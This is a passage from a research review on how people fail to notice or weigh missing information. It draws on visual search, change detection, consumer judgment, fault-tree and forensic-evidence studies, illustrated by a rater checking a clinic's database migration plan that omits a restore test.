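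People also make the opposite mistake and stop searching too soon, especially when targets are rare. In an experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), the motivated group took longer than the other group to answer "absent" and missed fewer targets, with no significant difference in false-alarm rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) also uses the time people take to answer "absent" as a measure of when they give up. In one of its experiments, adding probe trials to a block raised that time from 2,709 to 2,836 milliseconds.

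Finding one target can also make people stop searching early. *Satisfaction of search* (2026) found evidence of this in realistic scenes that could contain two targets. A conspicuous object that is not a target can have a similar effect, but Peng, He and colleagues (2025), in *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target turns early quitting*, found that the effect reversed when the object shared a feature with the target.

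### Confidence that something is absent

If people infer absence from a belief about what they would have seen, their confidence should depend on that belief even when it is wrong. Schipper and Mazor (2025), in *Confidence in absence as confidence in counterfactual visibility*, tested this with letters hidden in flickering visual noise. In their first experiment, 214 people decided whether a letter was present and rated their confidence. The letters were coarsely pixelated, which made the small ones slightly easier to detect than the large ones. Most people did not realise this. When asked afterwards, 92 said that small letters were harder to detect, and 38 said that large ones were.

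People were more confident when they correctly reported a letter in a small display than in a large one (0.83 against 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1), but more confident when they correctly reported no letter in a large display than in a small one (0.78 against 0.76). So their confidence that a letter was present followed how visible the letters were, while their confidence that no letter was present followed how visible they believed a letter would have been. These differences are small and shrank as people gained experience with the task. "Absent" answers were also 0.35 seconds slower than "present" answers on average, and people were less confident in them.

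People's lower confidence in "absent" answers is sensible, but it doesn't help them identify which of those answers are wrong. Men and Schütz analysed the choices of 22 students who saw two patches of noise for 0.8 seconds each. The students said whether each patch contained a small target and then chose the answer they trusted more. When they had found the target in one patch and missed it in the other, they trusted the correct answer 71% of the time. When both answers were "absent" and one was wrong, they trusted the correct answer 52% of the time, which was no better than chance. They trusted "absent" answers more for smaller patches, so they made some allowance for how much they might have missed. The test was difficult because 0.8 seconds allows only two or three glances and the students could not keep looking.

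People reason about their memories in a similar way. In studies that Mazor reviews, people were especially confident that their own name had not been on a list of names, because they assumed they would have remembered it. Strack and colleagues showed that a false belief could change such judgements. They led some people to think that common words are easier to remember than rare ones, and others to think the opposite. Those who believed common words were easier to remember were more likely to say that a common word had not been on an earlier list.

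### Additions and deletions

In a search task, people look for a target within a single display, whereas in a change-detection task they compare what they see with something they saw earlier. The best-known comparison of additions with deletions is by Agostinelli, Sherman, Fazio and Hearst (1986). *Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989) describes their experiments. Participants looked at line drawings of many objects, then later saw drawings of the same objects and had to say whether each one had changed. Some had, such as a car that had gained or lost a bumper.

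Participants were better at noticing additions than deletions. Seeing the original drawings more often helped them recognise unchanged objects and notice added features, but they did no better than chance on deletions even after six exposures. Since repetition helped with additions, poor memory for the drawings cannot fully explain why they missed deletions.

Agostinelli and colleagues thought that people start from the drawing in front of them and check its features against memory. People can notice an added bumper this way, but nothing in the new drawing prompts them to think of a deleted one. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants in advance what the test would involve, showed them a single object and tested them almost immediately. The researchers expected these participants to keep the first drawing in mind and check the second against it. The participants generally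 noticed deletions more often than additions, so the advantage for additions seems to depend on which version people start from.

Maki found a similar difference with text in an experiment with 32 students. They read descriptions of everyday activities, such as making a meal, one sentence at a time. Some sentences included a detail ("Karen decided to eat at about 6 p.m.") and others did not ("Karen decided what time to eat"). For a later test, Maki told the students that details might have been added or deleted, and they judged whether each sentence was the same or changed. Half the students took the test after ten minutes of another task, and the other half took it a week later.

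In the earlier test, students wrongly answered "same" for 39% of the sentences that had lost a detail and 15% of those that had gained one. A week later, the figures were 66% and 28%, and students also answered "same" for 74% of the sentences that had never contained a detail, so they could barely distinguish these from sentences that had lost one. They were more likely to notice an added detail if it was unexpected, such as Karen eating at 10 p.m., but whether a detail was expected made no difference to how often they noticed its deletion.

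Failing to recall the deleted details explains only part of this. In a second experiment, Maki showed students two versions of each sentence, one with a detail and one without, and asked them to choose the original. The students no longer had to recall the detail, but they were still better at recognising sentences that had originally lacked it. Maki suggests that people remember the general idea of an action, which fits both versions.

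The advantage for additions does not appear in every study of pictures. Mondy and Coltheart report in *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes* that some researchers using line drawings of scenes found that people identified deletions of parts of objects more often than additions, while others found that people identified additions of whole objects more often than deletions. The 1986 results therefore do not establish a general rule about how people see.

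### From displays to documents

The clinic's plan, which lacks a restore test, resembles a card with no target. If the plan included the test, the rater could stop looking as soon as she reached it, but she has to read the whole plan to establish that it is missing. The plain circle is a different case because it is on the card to be found. A closer equivalent to the circle would be a list of ten tasks in which nine name the person responsible and one does not.

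She also has to know what she is looking for, as everyone in the search experiments did. Without ONC's checklist, she may never start searching for a restore test. She would then stop when she reached the end of the plan, without having to decide whether she had searched enough. Methods that make people search for longer would give her more time with the text, but she still wouldn't know what to look for.

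If she has no objections by the end, she may conclude that nothing important is missing. That conclusion is reasonable only if she would have thought of anything important that was missing. The experiments on confidence suggest that how sure she feels will depend on whether she believes she would have thought of it, and that belief may have little to do with how much she knows about moving databases. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in those experiments had to think of the target for themselves.

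Some omissions are easier to notice because the surrounding text leads readers to expect something specific. In Mazor's example, a missing J is obvious between I and K but much harder to notice among scattered letters. A jump from step 4 to step 6 in a plan would be obvious for the same reason. A radiologist proofreading a report may notice a missing word because the sentence doesn't make sense without it. The missing restore test is harder to notice because the clinic's plan reads smoothly without it.

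The experiments on changes apply most directly when the rater has something to compare the plan with, such as the minutes of the staff meeting. If she reads the plan and checks each sentence against the minutes, she will find anything the plan added or altered, but she could easily miss a step that appears only in the minutes. If she instead goes through the minutes and checks the plan for each step, she will have to look for the restore test. Agostinelli and colleagues' second experiment suggests that she would notice more omissions this way, though it used drawings of single objects and a delay of moments.

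## Judging from incomplete descriptions

The clinic's rater doesn't know what to look for and has no earlier version to compare with, unlike the people in the search and change-detection experiments. Consumer researchers have often put people in a similar position by asking them to judge a camera, bicycle or car from a description that omits things a buyer would want to know.

### Short and long descriptions

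Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992), in *The role of prior knowledge and missing information in multiattribute evaluation*, asked people with different levels of knowledge about cameras to evaluate one. Some read about many good features, and others read a short description that listed only a few and left out features that mattered to them. People with low or moderate knowledge rated the camera about as favourably, and about as confidently, from either description. They were more cautious about the short description only when something made them aware that important information was missing. Experts were less likely to overrate the camera on limited evidence.

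A simple calculation shows why equal ratings are a mistake. Suppose nine features of a car matter equally, a buyer scores each from −4 to +4, and her overall rating is the average. A car that scores +3 on all nine features gets +3. Now suppose she knows only three of a car's features, each scoring +3, and has no reason to think the other six are better or worse than average. She should score those six at 0, which lowers the overall rating to +1. If she averages only the three known features, she gets +3 and rates the car as highly as one she knows scores +3 on all nine.

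The right rating won't always be +1. A car with a good engine and a good repair record probably has decent brakes too, so a sensible buyer might guess that the unknown features are somewhat better than average. But unless the known features predict the unknown ones perfectly, her rating should be below +3, and she should be less sure of it.

### Letting the description choose the criteria

In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) proposed that people give too much weight to the features a description mentions because they do not think of the others. In their explanation, most people have no fixed list of what makes a good bicycle, only a general sense that many features matter. The features they have just read about come to mind first, so they take their criteria from the description as well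 as their facts.

In the first experiment, 171 students each read one of two sets of four comments about a bicycle. One set covered cornering, riding comfort, frame strength and styling, and the other covered components, warranty, weight and ride. After ninety seconds the researchers took the comments away and asked the students to list the four to eight features most important in evaluating a bicycle. The students also took a short test of bicycle knowledge. The table shows the average number of features they listed from the set they had read and from the set they had not.

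| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | From the set they read | From the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

Students with low or moderate knowledge listed significantly more features from the set they had read than from the set they had not, but knowledgeable students did not. As the middle column shows, knowledgeable students mentioned the features they had read roughly as often as everyone else did, but they also thought of more of the features that the comments left out. This fits the proposed explanation well, though the last row is a rough estimate because there were only 18 knowledgeable students. Whether the comments were favourable, middling or unfavourable made no significant difference overall.

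The students may simply have listed what they remembered. Someone who has just read about frame strength can easily write down "frame strength", even if it would matter little to her when buying a bicycle. The second experiment therefore also measured ratings. All 83 participants read about a car, Brand A, with its price and three good features. Some also read about Brand B, which had a similar price and six good features, none of which appeared in the description of Brand A. They all listed the most important features of a car and then rated Brand A on scales from −4 to +4.

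Those who saw only Brand A gave it an average of 1.29, and those who also saw Brand B gave it 0.66. Only the first group's lists favoured Brand A's features. Participants whose lists leaned more towards those features tended to rate Brand A higher (a correlation of 0.36), and the difference between the groups was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for this. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues conclude that Brand B made people think of features they would otherwise have ignored. They acknowledge that Brand B could also have made Brand A look ordinary by setting a high standard of comparison.

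Another possible explanation is that people in conversation usually assume a speaker mentions what is relevant, so participants might reasonably have inferred that the features in the description were the important ones. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the effect, because the knowledgeable students did not show it and the instruction to list up to eight features implied that others mattered too. The first reason is not decisive, since people who already know what matters have less need to infer it from a description.

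If the explanation is partly right, it applies to the clinic's rater too. It's reasonable to assume that an experienced colleague's plan covers what matters, but the rater may assume the same of any plan that reads as though an experienced person wrote it.

### Reasons a car might not start

The best-known experiments on incomplete lists are older and concern probabilities. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail, with a main branch for each type of cause. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches, for the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism, and a seventh labelled "all other problems".

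The same researchers describe the procedure in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students imagined a hundred occasions on which a car failed to start and estimated how many were due to each branch. One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed, a different three for each group. The researchers warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", which was why the tree had a branch for everything else.

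Students with the full tree put 7.8% of the failures under "all other problems" and another 39% under starting, ignition and mischief, the branches missing from another group's tree. If the students in that group had allowed for the missing branches, their figure for "all other problems" would have been 46.8%, six times as high. It only doubled, to roughly 16%, and they assigned most of the remaining 31 percentage points to the three named branches they could see. A second study produced the same result, and people in it who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

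Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. They knew that cars have ignition systems, so ignorance can't explain their errors. Slovic and colleagues summarise the result as "out of sight, out of mind". On their account, people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and a diagram without an ignition branch does not prompt anyone to think of ignition faults.

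Later research found a greater benefit from expertise. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which calls the effect "pruning bias", reports that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but even they did not fully adjust for what was missing.

### Did people forget the missing branches?

*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* offers a rival explanation for such results. People may start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. If so, a person could remember ignition faults and still give "all other problems" too low a probability, simply because it is one of four categories.

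Equal division roughly accounts for the increase in the fault-tree study. It gives each of seven branches 14.3% and each of four branches 25%, so removing three branches would multiply the share of "all other problems" by 1.75, close to the doubling that occurred. However, the students' answers were below the equal share with both trees. Those with the shortened tree should have moved up from 25% towards 46.8%, but they finished at about 16%. They apparently thought that little could go wrong beyond the causes listed, as one would expect if the missing branches did not come to mind. The results probably reflect both equal division and a failure to think of the missing branches.

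The same arithmetic weakens one of the findings about cars. In the third experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 98 business students read about three good features of a car and then divided 100% of importance among the items on a list. The complete list had nine features and the short one had the three they had read about, and each ended with "all other attributes". Students gave the three features 34.7% on the complete list and 80.8% on the short one. Dividing importance equally among the items would have given them 30% and 75%. So the length of the list explains most of the difference, and favouring the features they had read about may have added only five or six percentage points in each case.

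The students' ratings of the car also changed, which matters more for the clinic's rater. Those who had worked through the complete list rated the car at 0.31 on average, and those with the short list rated it at 1.65. (The paper prints these means in the opposite order, but its text makes the direction clear.) The complete list gave the students no new facts about the car and only reminded them of six other things they might want to know. Since every student received one list or the other, the experiment can't show how much the complete list lowered the ratings and how much the short one raised them. Students in the second experiment who judged a single car without a list averaged 1.29 on the same scales, so both probably happened.

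People may also have stretched the categories that remained. A person who thinks of a corroded starter cable, and finds no branch for the starting system, might count it as a battery problem. Hirt and Castellan examined this possibility in 1988 and called it "category redefinition". If this happened, some people remembered the missing causes but put them in the wrong category. A rater could make the same mistake if she thought of a restore test, saw the line about comparing fifty records by hand, and decided that the comparison covered the test.

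### Missing objectives

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what to leave out. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, studied people's own omissions. They asked people facing an important personal decision to list all their objectives, then to mark the ones that applied to them on a fuller list the researchers had prepared. Across three studies, people had failed to think of nearly half the objectives they later marked, and they rated these almost as important as the ones they had listed. A case study at a technology company gave similar results.

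People may mark an objective on a prepared list partly because it sounds sensible, which would exaggerate how much they had missed. The finding is still relevant to a rater who has no source or checklist. If people overlook many of their own goals, which they know as well as anyone does, she will probably overlook some of the precautions in a database move. She might also recognise the restore test as essential once somebody mentioned it.

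Intelligence analysts face a similar difficulty. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a manual for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) warns that attention tends to focus on what is reported, and that thinking about what is missing takes conscious effort. He also notes that people are poor at thinking of all the possible explanations for a set of facts, and recommends that a group of analysts with different perspectives list the explanations together before anyone begins to judge them. For each explanation, the analysts should then ask what they would expect to see if it were true, and why they are not seeing some of it.

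Heuer's procedure separates making a list from judging against it, which addresses the problem that Sanbonmatsu and colleagues identified. The clinic's rater could do the same by writing down what the plan should contain before she opens it. Her list would still be incomplete, but it would not be drawn from the plan itself.

### Feeling informed

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) tested whether people realise when they have only part of the relevant information. The 1,261 participants read a story about a school that was running out of water and could either merge with another school or stay where it was. Some read arguments on both sides, and others read roughly half of that information, chosen to favour one option. Those with half the information felt about as well informed and as competent to decide as those with all of it. Their recommendations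 depended heavily on which half they had read, and they expected most other people to agree with them.

The participants in the car experiments were more realistic about how much they had been told. When Sanbonmatsu and colleagues asked whether the description of a single car was sufficient to evaluate it, on a scale from 0 to 9, the average answer was 3.31. In the experiment with lists, it was 3.90 after the short list and 3.12 after the complete one. All three averages are in the lower half of the scale, so the participants recognised, at least when asked directly, that they had little information. They still rated the car higher when nothing had drawn their attention to particular missing features.

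The difference may lie in the material, since three sentences are obviously too little to choose a car by, while an article with several arguments about a school looks complete. The clinic's two-page plan, with its schedule and commands, looks more like the article. A rater might also recognise that no plan covers everything, just as the students recognised that they knew little about the car, and still approve this one because she has no specific omission in mind.

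The evidence on confidence is less consistent than the evidence on ratings. Participants in the camera study were as confident with few features as with many. In the 2003 experiments, people were slightly more confident when they saw one car instead of two (1.58 against 1.11 on a scale from −4 to +4) and when they saw the short list instead of the complete one, but neither difference was statistically significant. Confidence was also almost unrelated to how much weight people gave the features they had read about (the correlation was 0.05), although the paper's discussion describes confidence as rising with that weight.

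### What a comparison reveals

Some studies have found that people do penalise missing information. *More than Meets the Eye* (1985) reports that people given descriptions of televisions that varied in completeness rated the televisions lower the more information was missing. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues also cite several studies in which people made more moderate judgements when they had less information. They reconcile these results with their own by looking at how many descriptions each person saw, since people can see what a sparse description lacks only if they have also read a fuller one.

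Comparison helps only if the other description mentions what the first one lacks. Brand B revealed the gaps in Brand A so well because the researchers gave it exactly the six features that Brand A's description omitted. If two drafts of the clinic's plan both lacked a restore test, comparing them would not bring it to mind. This is a particular concern when a rater compares two answers from the same AI system.

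Comparison can also distort a choice. Kivetz and Simonson (2000), in *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, studied options that share only some of their features. They built on a 1974 experiment by Slovic and MacPhillamy, in which people compared pairs of school students and predicted which would do better at university. Both students had a score for one quality, such as English skills, and each also had a score for a quality that the other had no score for. People gave a quality more weight when both students had a score for it, presumably because that made the comparison easy.

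Kivetz and Simonson point out that this habit can make people's preferences circular. In one of their examples, a consumer chooses between health clubs A, B and C. Each club's description gives two of three features, so any two descriptions have exactly one feature in common. Club A is better than B on the feature they share, B is better than C on theirs, and C is better than A on theirs. A consumer who relies mainly on the shared feature will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. At least one of these choices must be a mistake, whatever she wants from a health club. Kivetz and Simonson found that missing information often led to circular preferences in a series of studies with about 3,000 people recruited at an airport and a science museum.

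They also found that people interpreted gaps to suit the option they already preferred. Suppose a consumer notices that the driving time to club A is missing. If she finds A better on the shared feature, she may decide that the driving time doesn't matter much, but if she prefers the other club, she may give the missing time as a reason to reject A. Similarly, a rater comparing two plans could treat a missing restore test as a minor detail if she likes the plan and as a serious flaw if she prefers the other one.

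People who considered the importance of each feature before choosing were less susceptible to these effects, and so were people who generally enjoy thinking hard. The first finding agrees with the complete-list results in the car experiment, and it comes from different researchers using a different kind of task.

### Concrete thinking and good moods

People also notice gaps more readily on some occasions than on others. In *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014) found that people were more likely to notice missing information when they were thinking concretely rather than abstractly, and when the decision was close at hand rather than distant. People who habitually describe actions concretely, for example as "turning a key" instead of "securing the house", were also more likely to notice it. Noticing the gaps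 made people's ratings more moderate. The effect did not differ between major and minor features, though the researchers had some reason to expect that it would.

This seems plausible for plans. A rater who imagines the technician about to wipe the old server two weeks after the move is more likely to wonder whether the backup works than a rater who asks whether the plan is thorough. But this is a guess, because nobody in those studies had to find a missing step.

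In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues (2022) expected people in a good mood to be better at noticing what was missing. Earlier research gave this prediction mixed support. Some studies suggest that happy people rely more on stereotypes and brand names, which should make them more likely to miss omissions, but others suggest that they make more varied associations and solve problems more flexibly.

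In their first experiment, 39 students did a word-association task with either pleasant words, such as "joy" and "kittens", or neutral ones, such as "pencil". The pleasant words had improved mood in a separate trial with 22 people. The students then read about four good features of a pen, said how likely they were to buy it, and rated eight features, four of which the description had not mentioned. The results, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows.

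| Measure | Pleasant words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of buying the pen | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Rating of the features not mentioned | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Rating of the features mentioned | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. Mantel and colleagues take this to mean that students in a good mood noticed that information was missing and did not assume the rest of the pen was as good as the part they had read about. But in this experiment the researchers did not ask students whether they had noticed a gap before showing them the missing features, so the evidence that they noticed is indirect.

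Three further experiments brought the total to 476 people. In two of them, people in a good mood also reported a greater desire for more information, which is closer to what the researchers wanted to measure. The last experiment compared full and partial descriptions, and the effect appeared only with partial ones, so a good mood does not simply make people harder to please. Still, the first experiment was very small and the results come from a single paper, so they are not a strong reason to worry about a rater's mood.

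### How far the results apply to a plan

The fault-tree result has held up well. Fischhoff and colleagues reproduced it with students and with mechanics, and other researchers have since studied it under the name of pruning bias, disagreeing mainly about its cause. The product experiments, which used cameras, bicycles, cars and pens, produced broadly similar results, but they mostly varied the original idea instead of repeating an earlier experiment exactly. Frank Kardes is an author of the papers from 1992, 2003, 2014 and 2022, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be. The school result comes from a single study, but it was large, and its authors registered their plan in advance.

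The participants were mostly students with nothing at stake, and many were judging fictional products. A nurse who will depend on the records on Monday has more reason to be careful and probably knows more about what could go wrong. The results on knowledge suggest that knowing more would help her, although the mechanics show that years of experience are not always enough.

The descriptions also left out a great deal. Brand A's description gave three of nine features, and participants in the school study received about half the information, whereas the clinic's plan may contain thirty sensible steps and lack only one. In the averaging calculation, a car with eight known features at +3 and one unknown feature should get about 2.7, so a reader who ignored the gap and rated it 3 would be wrong by only 0.3. But averaging is a poor way to judge a plan, because the good steps do not make up for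 a backup that won't open. The experiments provide little evidence on whether people notice one serious gap in an otherwise full description.

Missing information also means something different in a plan than in a product description. A car has a repair record whether or not the description mentions it, and the buyer's mistake is to forget that she does not know it. If the clinic's plan does not mention a restore test, the technician has no such test to run, and the rater should mark the plan down for a known fault. The consumer experiments are a closer match for a report written after the move, because a report that did not mention a restore test would leave the reader unsure whether anyone had run one, just as the description of Brand A left buyers unsure about its brakes.

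## Drawing conclusions from events that did not happen and facts that were withheld

Two weeks after the move, the clinic's technician might send the rater a report listing the checks he ran. If it doesn't mention a restore test, she can infer that he probably either never tried to restore the backup or tried and failed, because he would almost certainly have mentioned a success. People often give this kind of absence too little weight as evidence, even when they know about it.

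### Letters that are not on the card

Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, tested whether people choosing between two explanations give more weight to what is present than to what is absent. The title refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence on the night of a crime is an important clue.

The participants were 126 students in Milan, who each solved 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. A table showed how many cards in each deck carried each of four or five letters. The students imagined that someone had picked a deck at random and drawn a card from it. They learned which letters were on the card and which were missing, then said whether the card more probably came from deck 1 or deck 2, or was equally likely to have come from either.

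A missing letter can be as informative as a present one. If 80 of the 100 cards in deck 1 have a B but only 20 of the 100 in deck 2 do, a card with a B is four times as likely to come from deck 1, and a card without a B is four times as likely to come from deck 2. In every problem, the present letters pointed to one deck and the missing letters to the other. Averaged over the problems, the two sets carried the same amount of information. The present letters were stronger evidence in six problems, the missing letters in another six, and the two balanced in the remaining six.

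Three groups of 42 students saw the numbers in different forms. The table below shows how many of every two problems they solved correctly, on average.

| Numbers the students saw | Present letters stronger | Missing letters stronger | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with each letter | 1.31 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Cards with and cards without | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Cards without each letter | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

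Someone guessing among the three answers would average 0.67 out of two. The students did no better than that on the problems where the answer depended on the missing letters, but they weren't guessing. In each group, more than half the answers to those problems named the deck that the present letters favoured.

The students in the last row could read the figure for a missing letter straight from the table, but had to subtract from 100 to get the figure for a present one. They still relied mainly on the present letters, except in the balanced problems, where they were no more likely than chance to choose the deck those letters favoured. So the effort of subtracting can't explain much of the bias.

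The students took some account of the missing letters. In the first group, they followed the present letters less often when the card had three present letters and two missing ones (0.97 times out of two) than when it had two of each (1.18). Cherubini and colleagues had expected this, because Newman, Wolff and Hearst had suggested that the bias towards presence comes from everyday experience. Most things are absent most of the time, so an event that occurs is usually more informative than one that doesn't. Attending to what is present would then be a useful habit in general, and would mislead people only in cases like the card problems. People may not realise they have this habit, since the students who followed the present letters more often were also more confident in their answers.

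The bias can weaken when something else takes the place of the missing feature. Rusconi, Crippa and colleagues (2012) compared features that can be removed, such as letters, with features such as colour, where a card that isn't red must be some other colour. People mostly followed the clues that were present with both kinds, but the bias was smaller for features like colour when the researchers also stated the probabilities explicitly.

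Professionals may do better with familiar material. The only earlier direct test that Cherubini and colleagues could find was a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead of physicians in a working clinic. The physicians showed no significant tendency to underestimate the diagnostic value of an absent symptom. Christensen-Szalansky and Bushyhead were cautious about this result because an absent symptom often accompanies a present one, and the physicians might have been responding to the present one.

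### Traces that the police did not find

In 2001 a Dutch court convicted a man of murdering a ten-year-old girl. He had confessed and then retracted it, and investigators had found none of his DNA at the scene. He spent about four years in prison before another man, whose DNA they had found there, admitted the crime. *The Feature Positive Effect in Legal Decision Making* (Eerland, 2012) opens with this case and reports a series of experiments on how people treat missing forensic evidence.

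In the first study, *Biased evaluation of incriminating and exonerating (non)evidence* (Eerland and Rassin, 2012), 188 Dutch law students read a 22-page file about a man suspected of assault. A control group read nothing more. The other four groups also read about three police inquiries, which looked for either incriminating evidence, such as the suspect's fingerprints on the victim's clothes, or exonerating evidence, such as an ulterior motive behind a witness's testimony. The inquiries either all succeeded or all failed.

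| Further evidence | Average estimate of guilt | Students who would convict |
|---|---|---|
| None sought | 68.3% | 58.3% |
| Incriminating, found | 83.7% | 82.9% |
| Incriminating, not found | 66.8% | 42.1% |
| Exonerating, found | 63.4% | 31.6% |
| Exonerating, not found | 70.9% | 45.7% |

Finding incriminating evidence raised the average estimate of guilt by about 15 percentage points, but a failed search for the same evidence lowered it by only 1.5. The gap was much smaller for exonerating evidence, which moved the estimate by about 5 points when the police found it and 2.5 when they didn't. Overall, the difference between the effects of finding and not finding evidence fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The students' verdicts showed no clear bias of this kind. Finding incriminating evidence raised the share who would convict by 25 points and failing to find it lowered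 the share by 16, so the two effects were much closer in size. The verdicts also varied a good deal by chance. Fewer students convicted after a failed search for exonerating evidence than in the control group, even though that failure should, if anything, have counted against the suspect.

In a second study, *Out of sight, out of mind*, Eerland, Post and colleagues (2012) gave 63 psychology students a similar file and then 32 separate sentences, half about traces that were present and half about traces that were missing. An eye tracker recorded how long the students looked at each part of a sentence. Afterwards they judged the suspect, wrote down everything they remembered from the sentences, and listed what they had used to reach their decision.

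| Evidence | Remembered | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating, present | 29.4% | 21.3% |
| Incriminating, absent | 28.8% | 12.9% |
| Exonerating, present | 39.2% | 19.6% |
| Exonerating, absent | 19.7% | 8.2% |

Whether a trace was present accounted for a large part of the variation in both memory (η² = 0.35, on a scale where 1 would mean all of it) and use (η² = 0.44). As the first two rows show, students remembered absent incriminating traces as often as present ones but said they had used them much less. They also spent slightly longer reading about absent traces than present ones, by an average of 24 milliseconds for each part of a sentence, so they hadn't skipped those sentences. However, the figures for use depend on the students' own accounts, and people do not always know what influenced them.

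Repeated reading did not eliminate the difference in memory. In another of Eerland's experiments, a group that read all the sentences aloud three times remembered more than a group that read them once. The first group still remembered more present traces (45.1%) than absent ones (40.9%), and the gap was not significantly smaller than in the second group. Eerland also had students hold four digits in mind while they read, and found no evidence that absent traces demand more working memory.

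In a further experiment, 55 students read a story about an attack on a barkeeper and estimated the suspect's guilt after every piece of evidence, so poor memory cannot explain the results. Each piece of evidence reported a trace as either present or absent. For example, some students read that the suspect appeared on the bar's security footage, and others read that he did not. The presence of a trace moved the estimate by 3.5 percentage points on average and its absence by 2.4, a moderate effect (r = 0.37).

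It is harder to say whether these differences are mistakes. Many attackers leave no fingerprints, so finding a suspect's prints on a victim can be strong evidence of guilt, while failing to find them is only weak evidence of innocence. A sensible reader would then change their judgment of guilt more after a successful search, as the students did. Eerland acknowledges this and reports pilot studies in which other students rated the two kinds of evidence as equally strong, but those students may have had the same difficulty in judging absences. The card problems provide better evidence of an error, because the right answer can be calculated from the numbers.

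Police line-ups are an exception, because researchers have measured how informative it is when a witness does not identify the suspect. Eerland describes a calculation by Wells and Lindsay (1980) from earlier experimental data. When the culprit was in the line-up, 84% of witnesses picked him out. When an innocent suspect stood in his place, 60% picked out the innocent man. With a hundred witnesses of each kind, there would be 144 identifications, of which 84 (58%) were correct. The other 56 witnesses would not pick the suspect, and for 40 of them (71%) he was innocent. In these data, a failure to identify the suspect was therefore more reliable evidence of innocence than an identification was of guilt. Yet Brandon and Davies observed in 1973 that witnesses who identified a suspect were called to court, while those who failed to do so were not.

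People do respond to a negative finding when it is prominent. In a mock trial by Jenkins and Schuller (2007), participants thought a man accused of drugging a woman was less likely to be guilty if a laboratory report showed no drugs in her blood or urine. The report had no such effect when an expert added that a negative test does not completely rule out drugging. Participants seem to have then disregarded the report entirely, although the expert's point, which was correct, only justified giving it less weight.

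### Why a seller should not stay silent

Unlike the missing fingerprints, which nobody arranged, a seller's silence about a product's weaknesses is a choice, and a buyer who knows this should be able to infer something from it. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a well-known argument that this inference should make such silence almost useless to the seller.

Suppose five companies sell backup services to clinics. An independent laboratory has tested each service and scored it from 1 to 5, with one service at each score. Each company knows its own score and can show buyers the certificate or withhold it, but cannot forge one. Buyers will pay a price equal to the score they expect.

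1. If every company kept quiet, buyers would expect the average score of 3. The companies with scores of 4 and 5 would earn more by showing their certificates, so they do.
2. Buyers now know that a silent company has a score of 1, 2 or 3, and expect 2 on average. The company with a score of 3 gains by showing its certificate.
3. The remaining silent companies have scores of 1 and 2, and buyers expect 1.5. The company with a score of 2 shows its certificate.
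4. Only the worst company is left, and buyers who see no certificate know that the score is 1.

This process is called unravelling. Buyers who assume the worst about any silent company reach the last step at once, and every company except the worst then has a reason to disclose, even if no law requires it.

The argument assumes that the company knows its score, can prove it at little or no cost, and cannot fake the proof, and that buyers know all this. If any of these assumptions is false, silence can be innocent. A small firm may never have paid for a test, for example, and whoever wrote the clinic's plan may have left out the restore test because he didn't think of it. A buyer or rater who always took silence to mean the worst would be too suspicious in such cases.

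The argument also assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose 60% of buyers take silence to mean average quality and offer 3, while the other 40% correctly work out which companies are silent. If the two worst companies say nothing, the second group offers 1.5, and the average offer is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4. The company with a score of 2 is better off keeping quiet, so unravelling stops there. If the first group made up only 20% of buyers, the average offer would be 1.8 and that company would show its certificate. Only the worst company would stay silent, but it would still receive an average offer of 1.4 for a service worth 1.

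### How people read a sender's silence

People may fail to notice that information has been withheld, or they may notice and conclude too little from its absence. Both mistakes leave a buyer with too high an opinion of the product, so researchers who measure only her final opinion cannot tell which one she made. The help she needs depends on the mistake. A buyer who has not noticed that a certificate is missing needs someone to point it out, while one who has noticed needs to ask why the company didn't show it.

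Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, isolated the second mistake in a laboratory game. A sender could disclose or withhold information that a receiver did not have. Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, so the game did not fully unravel. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act. Those expectations were accurate on average, so senders were right to think that they could benefit from withholding unfavourable information.

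The receivers were the ones who misjudged the situation, as many of them did not think undisclosed information was as bad as it was. They could hardly have overlooked the silence, because the sender's only decision in the game was whether to disclose. Their actions also closely followed their stated beliefs, so they were not simply careless in acting on a correct belief.

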